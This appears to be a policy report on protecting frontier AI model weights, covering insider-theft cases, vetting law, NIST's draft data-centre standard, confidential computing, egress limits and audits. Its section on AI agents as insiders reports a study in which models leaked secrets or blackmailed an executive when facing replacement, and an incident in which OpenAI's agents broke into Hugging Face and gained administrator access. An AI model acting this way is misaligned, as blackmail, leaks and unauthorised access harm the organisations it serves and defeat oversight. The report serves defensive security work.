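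According to the indictment, Ding made the first upload on 21 May 2022. Google noticed a different upload in early December 2023, when he was in China. He told an investigator that he had uploaded the files because he wanted evidence of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. On about 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the head of a company. It then suspended his access and searched his network history, and only then found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after the first.

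Trial evidence showed that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he did it in the three weeks after he signed the statement. Under a removal rule like the Energy Department's, Google would have suspended his access at the first suspicion and searched the logs at once.

The indictment alleges that a colleague scanned Ding's badge on three days in December while Ding was in China, so that Google's logs showed him at the office. Google's software could raise an alarm if someone's badge and network connection were in different places, but it could not identify who was holding the badge.

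A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling, which found no indication that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, and each carried a maximum sentence of ten years. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned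 over US AI trade-secret theft*.

A sentence of that length may not deter someone whom a rival has offered a fortune. The case may also make Google's defences look better than they are, because Ding appeared at an investor conference, which a more discreet thief would not have done. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence department official, told The Wire China that other cases show similar behaviour but "not quite as blatantly"; Ding had advertised Google's software in China.

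### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. OpenAI confirmed the discovery and said it had traced the device to an employee, dismissed him and called the FBI. On 9 October, police arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

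No court has yet decided whether the OpenAI employee hid a recording device in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports the complaint's allegation that cameras recorded him about six times in September near the room, which he was not authorised to use. OpenAI then put a camera inside the room, and the FBI says it filmed him checking behind the television. He also allegedly left a bag in another room with his wallet, his identification and a second recorder. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the prosecutors' press release, adds that the company believed the first device had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted.

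The complaint does not explain why he might have wanted any recordings. Prosecutors told the court that he had frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family and might therefore flee (Al-Monitor, 2026, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). Such contact would not show that he was working for a government. The judge ordered him held on 19 October. By 25 November he was free on bond, and his lawyer was looking forward to defending the case (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

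OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, he was targeting conversations, which protections for the weight file would not cover. The company found the device within days, much faster than Google found Ding's uploads, but a physical object is easier to find than a copied document.

### Applicants and office walls

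Anthropic warned investors in its stock market filing that it has been, and expects to be, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could put pressure on staff after they join. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes the filing but does not say how many such applicants there were or who sent them. US prosecutors have brought many cases over North Koreans who obtained remote technology jobs under stolen or invented identities. The obvious defence is a careful identity check, like the first step of the nuclear rule, ideally with a meeting in person before the new employee receives a computer.

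Constantin also summarises a Financial Times investigation from November 2026 into how developers protect themselves:

- OpenAI has hired from the CIA, closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private meeting rooms apart from public ones. An FBI veteran of nearly 24 years runs its corporate security.
- Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It says it has strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk.
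- Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

These measures resemble parts of the government programmes, but outsiders know about them mainly from the companies and from unnamed people familiar with their plans. None of the three companies has published how many people can reach its weights, how often it repeats background checks or how quickly it removes access. Under Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025, its security standard at the time was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders recruited by a state, so the two-person authorisation the company announced that month was not a promise to stop them.

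### Why organisations miss insiders

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, collected past failures in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They found that insiders had carried out or helped with nearly all the thefts of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They first warn against assuming that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations. Managers at a company full of friends and former classmates may be especially likely to assume this.

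Bunn and Sagan also warn against relying on background checks. A check covers someone's past, but people can change after they are hired because of debt, resentment, ideology or a threat to a relative. Colleagues may then see warning signs and explain them away. Bunn and Sagan cite the example of Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Hasan's colleagues had heard him make alarming statements, but his superiors gave him favourable evaluations and transferred him to Fort Hood, which was easier than confronting him.

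The Ding case fits two more of their lessons. Staff often break security rules to be helpful, as the colleague who scanned the badge may have done. Organisations also tend to judge each warning sign separately. In early December, Google accepted an innocent explanation for one upload and did not search for others until it learned something unrelated. An insider-threat official under 32 CFR 117 is supposed to connect such facts.

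Resentment is another cause, and heavy monitoring can increase it. Bunn and Sagan advise employers to treat complaints fairly because disgruntled staff are more dangerous. This is particularly difficult for AI developers because some of their employees believe the company is taking unacceptable risks. An internal-risk team may struggle to distinguish someone who reports a safety problem to a regulator from someone who leaks secrets. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers from retaliation for raising serious safety concerns. A developer should therefore keep its internal-risk staff away from reports that the law protects.

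Even thorough vetting leaves some risk from insiders. In August 2014 someone inside the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium deliberately drained the lubricating oil from a turbine, which shut the reactor down for months. Everyone who could have done it had passed the plant's checks. Investigators never identified the person responsible.

### What a private employer may check

A nuclear plant can send an applicant's fingerprints to the FBI because Congress requires it. An AI developer generally has to hire a commercial screening firm, which searches court and credit records. Neither the plant nor the developer can see what intelligence agencies know about an applicant's foreign contacts. Under the former chemical security programme, the government checked names against its terrorist watch list, and private companies still chose their own staff. A similar service for the few hundred people who can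 reach a frontier model's weights would help developers without turning them into cleared contractors. It would need an appeals process, because a secret list can contain mistakes that applicants cannot discover.

American employment law also prevents private employers from doing some of the vetting that the Energy Department does. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act stops most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars medical examinations before a job offer, and allows them for existing staff only when they relate to the job and the business needs them. Many psychological tests count as medical examinations. An employer that uses a screening firm needs the applicant's written permission and must give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. In California, where several leading developers are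 headquartered, most employers may not ask about criminal records before making a conditional offer.

These laws permit a serious programme. California restricts credit checks but exempts some jobs with access to trade secrets. Employers may monitor their own computers within limits, remove unneeded access and require two people for an export. Measures that examine a person's mind, finances and private life year after year are harder to copy. Nuclear regulators can require them because a law provides a justification that courts accept. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, and should then apply the requirement only to people who can read or change the weights. In the European Union, data protection law permits employers to process criminal records only where a public authority controls the process or specific legislation allows it. A developer that follows the EU Code's advice on background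 checks may therefore have to run different checks in different countries.

### Researchers from abroad

The strictest American programmes require citizenship, a rule AI developers could not adopt without losing many of their best staff. MacroPolo, a US think tank, found in its *Global AI Talent Tracker* that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States, though a first degree is only a rough guide to nationality.

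Such a rule might also be illegal. Employers generally may not reject permanent residents or refugees because they are not citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. They also generally may not discriminate by national origin. A developer can therefore limit work on a Pentagon project to cleared citizens more easily than it can limit access to its own training cluster in the same way.

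There is still reason for concern, because a government may threaten an employee's relatives at home to put pressure on a researcher who has done nothing wrong. Ding is a Chinese national and Alfozan is Saudi. But two cases, one of them unproven, are too few to judge thousands of foreign researchers by, and Snowden was an American with a clearance. It would be fairer to base the rules on access, so that everyone who can export weights has to report foreign travel, outside jobs and approaches from strangers, whatever their nationality. A confidential contact at the company or the FBI could help employees under pressure before they give in. Ding's undisclosed role at two companies would have broken a rule of this kind wherever the companies were based.

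### Staff who work for someone else

A plant owner is responsible for everyone who enters unescorted, including contractors. CIP-004 requires the power company to verify that its contractors' staff have passed their checks. At an AI data centre with several owners, nobody has that responsibility by default. The developer may vet its researchers thoroughly but know nothing about the technician who replaces drives for the cloud company or the electrician who works for the landlord. The contractor who reportedly helped an unauthorised group use Mythos Preview was employed by a firm other than the developer.

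The developer can close much of this gap by contract. It can require its cloud company to run agreed checks, to name everyone with access to the halls that hold unencrypted weights, and to remove anyone within a day of a request. It should ask for proof that the checks took place but not for the results, since it doesn't need to see a technician's credit history. Large cloud companies may resist special terms for one tenant. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft doesn't help much here because it leaves personnel to a companion project. A common standard would spare technicians a separate check for every tenant, much as shared records do for workers who move between nuclear plants.

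### Know-how that leaves with its owner

A departing researcher may remember how to train a better model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways in which such algorithmic insights can leak. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence and weak internal processes as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An employee may also unintentionally reveal an insight at a conference or a party.

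The protections for a weight file depend on the file being large, stored in known places and needed by few people. Insights about how to build models often have none of these properties. A training method, for example, may exist in code, a design document, a chat message and the minds of everyone who worked on it. Workshop participants pointed out that even the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. An insight's value is unrelated to how hard it is to steal. Outsiders can also infer some insights from a product's behaviour, which vetting staff cannot prevent.

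The loss can be large. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Over a year, that gives:

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

A rival that obtained and applied a year's worth of such insights could therefore match a result with little more than a third of the computing power. It could also use them in every later model, whereas stolen weights would give it only one model. But it would still need its own chips, data and skilled engineers.

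Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people know the whole. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff working on the o1 model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared office space. Stronger versions require isolated offices, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These measures slow research, because people who cannot compare notes repeat each other's mistakes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this conflict between security and research speed to be sharper than it is for weights.

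Employees keep what they know when they leave a developer. California generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so know-how regularly moves between developers lawfully, although a new employer still may not use a former employer's trade secrets. A developer therefore has to choose the few insights that justify tight control and accept that the rest will spread.

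### AI agents as insiders

An insider is any person or system that an organisation has trusted with access. AI agents now write code, run experiments and manage computers inside the companies that build them, often with an engineer's permissions. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at fictional companies. Some models leaked secrets to a competitor or blackmailed an executive when their instructions conflicted with the company's plans or when they faced replacement. The researchers had designed the scenarios to leave few other options and knew of no such case in real use. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator access at OpenAI.

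The steps of a vetting programme still apply to AI agents, in a different form. Safety testing replaces the background check, and a developer has to repeat it for every new version because a good record for one model does not carry over to the next. Each agent needs its own identity, so that logs show which agent did what, and only the permissions its task requires. Removing an agent is simpler than removing a person, because an operator can suspend it on a weak suspicion without harming anyone's career.

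Two-person rules need the most care when applied to AI agents. They work because two people rarely share the same motive at the same time. Two agents that run on the same model share their training and may share its flaws, so one may approve an action the other should not have attempted. An agent's request to copy or move weights should therefore need approval from a person who has time to read it.

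## Protection inside the computing environment

A rule that a person must approve every copy of the weights works only if the computers enforce it. An intruder who controls the right machine may be able to bypass the approval step. A data centre's computers therefore need defences that stop, or at least delay, a thief whom the guards and background checks have missed. The United States has no finished standard for these defences, but NIST has published a draft analysis as groundwork for one.

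### NIST's draft, SP 800-239

Guo and Tomlinson wrote the draft, Special Publication 800-239, after the White House's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. They began with scientific supercomputers, whose security NIST had already analysed, and looked for differences. An AI data centre has more specialised chips, serves more varied users and exchanges more data with outside systems. They divide its computers into four zones:

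- The access zone connects the data centre to the outside world. Customers' requests arrive there through a gateway, and administrators log in there.
- The management zone holds the machines that administrators use to configure, schedule and monitor everything else.
- The computing zone holds the AI chips that train and run models, and the fast networks between them.
- The storage zone holds training data, checkpoints and finished models.

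Weights sit in the storage zone as files and move into the chips' memory in the computing zone when a model runs. Anyone who steals them over a network has to get them out through the access zone or the administrators' connections.

The draft covers 14 groups of threats and challenges. Some are familiar, such as distillation, compromised suppliers and insiders, a group in which Guo and Tomlinson include AI agents. Others come from the way AI data centres work. Tenants who share chips may be able to see traces of each other's data. Developers who train one model across several sites depend on long-distance links that attackers can target. Faulty chips can also produce wrong results without warning, which could damage a training run even without an attacker.

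Shared sites also create what the draft calls a three-way "trust dilemma". Customers want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to keep the weights secret, and the operator has to guard against harmful programs from its tenants.

Guo and Tomlinson's remedies are mostly general. They recommend logging requests and answers at the gateway so that staff can spot distillation. Under their "zero trust" approach, every user, device and program must continuously prove its identity, even inside the network. They also recommend that a person approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service, that chips check their built-in software before they start, and that operators design security in from the beginning.

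The draft does not specify the minimum strength of attacker that a site must withstand, and it sets no numerical limits. It covers caps on outgoing data in one sentence, which applies to "some high-security AI data centers". An operator could not use the draft to work out whether its site would withstand a foreign intelligence service. Guo and Tomlinson do not claim that it could, and they conclude that AI data centres lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices. IAPS reached a similar conclusion with input from 21 experts. It proposed writing a standard in phases, starting with current best practice and ending with protection against the most capable states.

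The draft also leaves the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to separate work. This makes the task manageable, but attacks can cross the boundary. For example, a technician with a valid badge could plug a device into the management network, turning a personnel risk into a computing risk. Someone will have to make sure that there are no gaps between the two sets of guidelines.

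Comments on Guo and Tomlinson's draft closed on 25 September 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a later version by early December. The guidance will be voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley Rein expects that it may become a condition of federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have (*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, 2026). The firm also notes that the draft describes security as a shared responsibility but puts more emphasis on the data centre's operator. For model weights, much of the responsibility has to fall on the developer, who decides how many copies exist and who may approve new ones.

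NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of them agree. Section 1513 calls for the most capable AI to have protection similar to that of national security systems, so the Pentagon will probably need stricter rules than NIST's for its top level.

### Why general standards fit badly

In February, the Foundation for American Innovation had compared existing standards, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the international standard ISO 27001 and the audit scheme SOC 2, with the way a large training cluster works. It found that these standards work well in the settings they were written for, but that several of their assumptions do not hold in a training cluster.

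One assumption is that the important traffic crosses the network's edge, where a firewall can examine it. In a training cluster, most traffic stays inside, because thousands of chips constantly exchange partial results. According to VentureBeat, the links within one rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can carry 130 terabytes per second. Inline inspection, in which all traffic passes through a device that checks it, is impractical at such speeds, and the networks between AI chips have no place for the device. Operators have to compensate by controlling which programs run on the chips and checking what leaves the cluster.

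The management plane is a second weak area. Each server has a small controller that works independently of the main operating system, which administrators use to restart the server, change its settings and update its firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware. Someone who took over the management plane could affect a whole cluster from below the level where ordinary security software works. The Foundation wants operators to isolate this network and give it the strictest protection on the site. IAPS lists management networks among the possible routes for stealing weights, so limiting only the main internet connection would leave this route open.

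Malicious changes to firmware can survive a new operating system or even a new disk. Chips, network cards and switches all have firmware, and an operator has to trust all of it. Only a few companies make the most important AI hardware, so buyers have little leverage to demand better security.

Operators have to protect checkpoints from tampering as well as theft. If someone alters a checkpoint and training later resumes from it, the damage can carry over into the finished model. The Foundation recommends strong access and integrity controls for checkpoint storage. Guo and Tomlinson describe a method that could make training less dependent on checkpoints. When a machine fails, the others recompute only the lost part of the current step. Guo and Tomlinson recommend this method to keep training going, but a developer that needs checkpoints less often might also keep fewer of them.

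Attacks are also harder to detect at this scale. Monitoring tools made for offices may not cope with the volume of data, and stopping a suspicious job wastes expensive computing time. The industry has no common vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft or checkpoint tampering. The Foundation recommends an agreed list of incident types with a response plan for each. Such a list might have helped OpenAI's leaders recognise the early warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

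### A control overlay

The Foundation's main proposal is to adapt an existing standard, NIST SP 800-53, with a control overlay. The standard is a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies and many of their contractors already use. Many of the controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to run a test. An overlay fills in the blanks for one type of system, adds requirements and explains where a control needs a substitute. NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2025) is a draft overlay for supercomputers, and NIST has been working on overlays for AI systems in general.

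The most detailed overlay of SP 800-53 for model weights is the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), released as version 0.1 in March. One SP 800-53 control requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to test its defences at intervals it chooses. A company could try to satisfy that control with software that scans outgoing files. The overlay adds a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

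Another control calls for a variety of technologies, so that one flaw does not affect everything. The overlay makes this specific by requiring any link between sites to pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers. An inspector could check this requirement far more easily than a general instruction to use varied equipment.

An overlay is faster to write than a new standard, and companies that already follow SP 800-53 can see what they have to add. But an overlay cannot require equipment that nobody makes. Where the Foundation found no inspection point in the chip networks, engineers will have to invent one or find a substitute. Thiergart and colleagues also limited their first version to measures that take years to prepare, so the list is far from complete.

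### Fewer copies and shared approval

Thiergart and colleagues create "weight enclaves" to apply RAND's advice to keep fewer copies of the weights in fewer places. An enclave is an isolated part of the network for systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train or run the model. It contains as little software as possible, and every program must be tested and digitally signed before it can run. Researchers who only need to query the model send requests from outside the enclave.

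Shared approval protects the remaining copies. According to Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, an internal standard for its more capable models, an employee who needs access to weights proves their identity with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's authorisation. A stolen password is therefore not enough to gain access. Permission also expires automatically, so security staff have fewer periods of access to monitor.

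According to the same report, partners that host Anthropic's models must have equivalent controls, including access approval, audit logs, penetration tests and protection against insiders. This requirement is a useful precedent now that Claude runs in a competitor's data centre, although the report does not explain how Anthropic checks that partners comply.

OpenAI describes similar measures in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, which covers models that fall under the EU AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists encryption of unreleased weights, approval by several people for sensitive actions, and sandboxes with restricted outbound traffic. SecurityWeek reported in August that, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI also redrew its network boundaries so that one compromised program could not reach the internet or internal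 networks by itself.

### Encryption in use and attestation

Encrypting stored files is routine, but a chip normally has to decrypt model weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing protects the decrypted weights by keeping them in a part of the hardware that other software on the machine cannot read. Even an administrator with full control of the server should see only encrypted data.

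The protection depends on attestation, in which hardware proves what it is and what it is running. NVIDIA's technical documentation describes a design that works roughly like this:

1. The developer delivers the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key in a separate service.
2. The server produces evidence about its hardware, its software and the state of its AI chips.
3. The key service checks this evidence for signs of tampering.
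4. If the check succeeds, the service releases the key, and the server decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

A developer could use such a system to run its model in someone else's data centre without trusting the owner's staff with the weights. If a disk were stolen, the developer could also withhold the key needed to decrypt it. Anthropic published a design for confidential inference with the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. Anthropic described the design as one component of its efforts to protect weights, and its white paper also covers users' data. Irregular notes that RAND's 2024 report recommended confidential computing for securing weights. The report includes it among the defences for SL4 and SL5.

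Today's chips do not yet meet the highest level. Thiergart and colleagues found that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and that commercial suppliers exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. The researchers want AI chips that can protect their own memory even if the rest of the server is compromised. Even with better chips, attestation shows only that approved software is running. That software may still have flaws, and a combination of permitted operations may leak data.

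Support for confidential computing also varies between suppliers. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the blogger elsiejang1, reports that Google's TPU chips did not yet offer it in April 2026, and adds that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them. Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so it cannot rely on one supplier's protections everywhere.

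Outsiders have difficulty checking any of this hardware. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes this as the biggest problem with using such hardware to monitor compliance with AI agreements. A developer has a smaller version of the same problem, because it has to trust the chip maker's account of how the chip behaves.

VentureBeat cites an industry survey in which 75 per cent of organisations said they were adopting confidential computing, though only 18 per cent had it in production and the other 57 per cent were running pilots. The survey covered organisations in general, so it is weak evidence of how many frontier models run this way.

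### Egress limits

The defences above try to keep a thief away from readable weights. An egress limit assumes that they have failed and slows the thief's exit. The one-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up two terabytes, and each byte is eight bits:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 = 16,000,000,000,000 bits

Dividing by the permitted speed gives the shortest time in which the file could leave:

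| Limit on outgoing data | Time to move 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | About 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

Storing the model at one byte per parameter would halve these times. Smaller models get much less protection. An attacker could copy out the largest LLaMA model, which is about 130 gigabytes, in less than three hours at 100 megabits per second.

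Delaying a transfer helps only if someone notices and stops it in time, just as barriers help only if guards respond. At 10 gigabits per second, the whole file could be gone within the 30 minutes OpenAI's staff now have to establish that a severe alert is false. At 100 megabits per second, the day shift could still stop the transfer before most of the file had left, even if the night shift missed it.

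RAND found that skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years, however, so the most cautious limit is one that works without an alarm. Thiergart and colleagues want limits low enough to make theft impractical even if nobody detects it. They also want hardware to enforce them, so that an intruder who gains control of the software cannot simply raise the limit. To make the transfer of two terabytes take a year, an operator would need a limit of:

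16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 507,000 bits per second

That is half a megabit per second, about the speed of early home broadband. The limit also has to cover every network connection out of the enclave.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that uses egress limits. In May 2025 it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which it described as less conventional than its other measures. It expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult. The work had already required the company to learn what data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks. The announcement gives no speeds, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. OpenAI's "restricted egress" is weaker evidence of the same defence because it may refer to where data can go rather than how fast it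 can leave.

### Why customers make strict limits difficult

A model that serves the public has to send out a constant stream of answers. Suppose that a million people are receiving answers at once, that each gets 50 tokens per second and that a token takes up four bytes. These figures are only for illustration. The service would need:

1,000,000 × 50 × 4 × 8 = 1,600,000,000 bits per second

An egress limit of 1.6 gigabits per second would accommodate those customers, but a thief could also move two terabytes out at that speed in less than three hours. The limit of half a megabit per second, which would delay the thief for a year, could serve only about 300 people at once. Images and video would use up the allowance much faster.

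One solution is to make the answers smaller. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a paper with two co-authors from Anthropic, studied how far answers can be compressed. In one method, a model rewrites its answer more concisely, and a program then uses a language model's predictions to compress the text. This reduced answers to about three per cent of their original size. In the example above, the million customers would then need 48 megabits per second, and sending out two terabytes at that rate would take almost four days. The disadvantages are that this takes extra computing, changes the wording and requires a language model outside the protected area to decode the text.

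Rinberg and colleagues also tried a more extreme method, modelled on the game Twenty Questions. A small model attempts a problem and generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, which a large model answers, so only ten bits have to cross the boundary. On the easier benchmarks, the small model then solved between 23 and 72 per cent of the problems that it had failed and a larger model had solved. When it answered its own questions instead, it still solved between 19 and 67 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the small model's extra reasoning, and the large model's ten bits added much less. On the harder benchmarks, the small model still failed most such problems even with the large model's help.

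Ordinary design choices can also save capacity. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from answers before they leave the enclave, and placing systems inside the enclave if they exchange a lot of data.

Egress limits also conflict with training across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables to train a model across them. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each enclave within a single facility and require encrypted physical media for any transfer above the limit. They acknowledge that this could make training across sites infeasible, and have asked for other ideas. A developer whose largest site is too small for its next model would have to choose between faster training and a strict limit.

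### Isolated networks

A developer could disconnect the network for its most sensitive work entirely from the outside world, creating an air gap. Thiergart and colleagues require this at SL5. They have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own research and earns more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. Such a developer could operate while sending out far less data than a public chatbot does.

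Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, provides some evidence of how practical isolated networks are. In May the company doubted that they would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows on isolated networks, mostly to measure the loss of productivity, but had not added matching physical security. It now plans to run some inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". The roadmap does not report how large the loss of productivity was.

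A second Anthropic prototype checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. The company also began signing all token traffic on its internal systems, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. This work mainly defends against tampering, which an egress limit does not address.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's August 2026 design is for purpose-built sites that run finished models and protect them at SL5. It divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important components behave as specified. They would design everything from the overall concept down to the circuits and leave out every feature the site does not need.

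The site would have limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted entry. A company that changes its products every few weeks could hardly work this way. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, whose users may accept an older model and slower changes in return for security.

RAND says such sites can be built today with proven technologies. This is consistent with its 2024 view that SL5 was out of reach for an internet-connected model and might need five years of development. The new design gives up the open connection and frequent changes that made the earlier problem so hard. It covers only inference, so a thief could still target the same model during training or at a less secure site.

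The claim still needs a practical test. RAND itself recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes, and proven components can fail when engineers combine them in a new way. In an earlier report, from 2024, RAND warned that adequate security would require far more investment than developers were on course to make. Spending late may not be enough, because new chip security features take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, and therefore urge them to negotiate with chip suppliers while the designs can still change.

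## Audits, inspections and tests

Outsiders mostly have to take a developer's word that its access rules, egress limits and vetting exist and would stop a thief. Regulators and customers can check through compliance audits, in which auditors confirm that the required controls exist and that staff follow them, and performance tests, in which testers play the attacker to see whether the controls stop them.

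To check an egress limit, which restricts how much data can leave a network, an auditor would read the policy, look at the settings and confirm that a manager reviews them every quarter. A tester would try to move a two-terabyte dummy file out of the data centre and record how much had left before anyone cut the connection. The audit covers more, including things no mock attack would test, such as whether the company checks references, but auditors tend to find only the faults that somebody thought to put on their checklist.

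### Audits that companies buy

Accounting firms write SOC 2 reports using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company being audited describes its system and controls, and the accountants give an opinion on whether these meet the criteria. Only the security criteria are required, but the company can add others, such as confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

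The accountants check samples, which suits some risks better than others. Suppose that a company removed access late for 2 per cent of departing employees, and the accountants examine 25 departures. The chance that they see even one late removal is:

1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40 per cent

That may be good enough for a payroll system, but a developer protecting model weights has to worry about even one former engineer who could still log in.

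ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security risks. A company lists its risks, chooses controls and explains which of the standard's 93 reference controls it has left out. An accredited certification body visits every year and renews the certificate every three years. The company decides what the certificate covers, which can be as little as one product or one office.

FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for cloud services, is stricter. The cloud company pays an accredited assessor to check up to about 400 controls and carry out a penetration test, in which authorised testers look for ways in. The company then reports newly found flaws every month and repeats the assessment every year.

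CMMC, the Pentagon's scheme for contractors, has three levels. Companies at level 1 assess themselves, and those at level 2 must meet 110 requirements. Government assessors examine the few companies at level 3, which must also run penetration tests. The suspended second phase would have required an outside assessment for many level 2 contracts, so for now most contractors still assess themselves. Crowell & Moring noted that many contractors had been unprepared even for the start of the scheme, and the AI companies that section 1513 would add may also be unprepared.

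### A $10 million fine on the grid

NERC writes the grid standards, and regional bodies under it audit power companies, the most important ones about every three years. Electricity users pay for these audits through a levy, so the audited company neither chooses nor pays its auditor.

In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty against a company, then its largest of the kind, for 127 violations of its security standards. It rated 13 of the violations as serious risks, 62 as moderate and 52 as minimal. Some had lasted for years. The company had reported some itself, and auditors had found others. NERC blamed weak management involvement and departments that did not work together, and the company agreed to reorganise how it oversaw compliance.

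NERC withheld the company's name, but journalists identified it as Duke Energy, which had revenue of about $24.5 billion in 2018. The fine works out at:

$10,000,000 ÷ 127 ≈ $79,000 per violation

Duke earned that much revenue in about two minutes, and the whole fine in under four hours. The law allowed roughly $1.2 million per violation per day, so the maximum fine would have exceeded $150 million even if each violation had lasted only one day. For a company this size, the cost of the repairs and the embarrassment probably mattered more than the fine. In 2020, NERC and the federal energy regulator reduced the potential for embarrassment when they decided to stop publishing even redacted notices of security violations, because attackers might learn from them.

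### Reviews of cleared contractors

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects most companies that hold classified information. Its staff interview employees, examine computers and storage, and look at how the company protects the particular secrets it holds. They then give the company one of five ratings, from superior to unsatisfactory. The agency decides how often to visit based on risk, normally no more than once a year. Between visits, the company must inspect itself and a senior manager must certify the result.

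A company that receives an unsatisfactory rating can lose its clearance and, as a result, all its classified work. A developer that wants Pentagon contracts would take that threat more seriously than a $79,000 fine.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The NRC regularly tests whether guards, staff and machines together would stop a determined attacker, which none of these schemes does. It runs the tests at power reactors and at two fuel plants that hold bomb material. In a force-on-force exercise, a mock attack team with the abilities in the design basis threat tries to reach and "destroy" a set of equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core. Both sides carry laser equipment instead of live weapons, and a separate shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

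According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, the agency carried out 18 such inspections in 2025, with 33 exercises. It rated 30 of them effective, one marginal and two ineffective. The NRC treats an ineffective exercise as a performance deficiency and rates its seriousness. In 2025 it graded no reactor finding above "green", its mildest category, so an owner that loses a mock battle may face few consequences beyond having to correct the fault.

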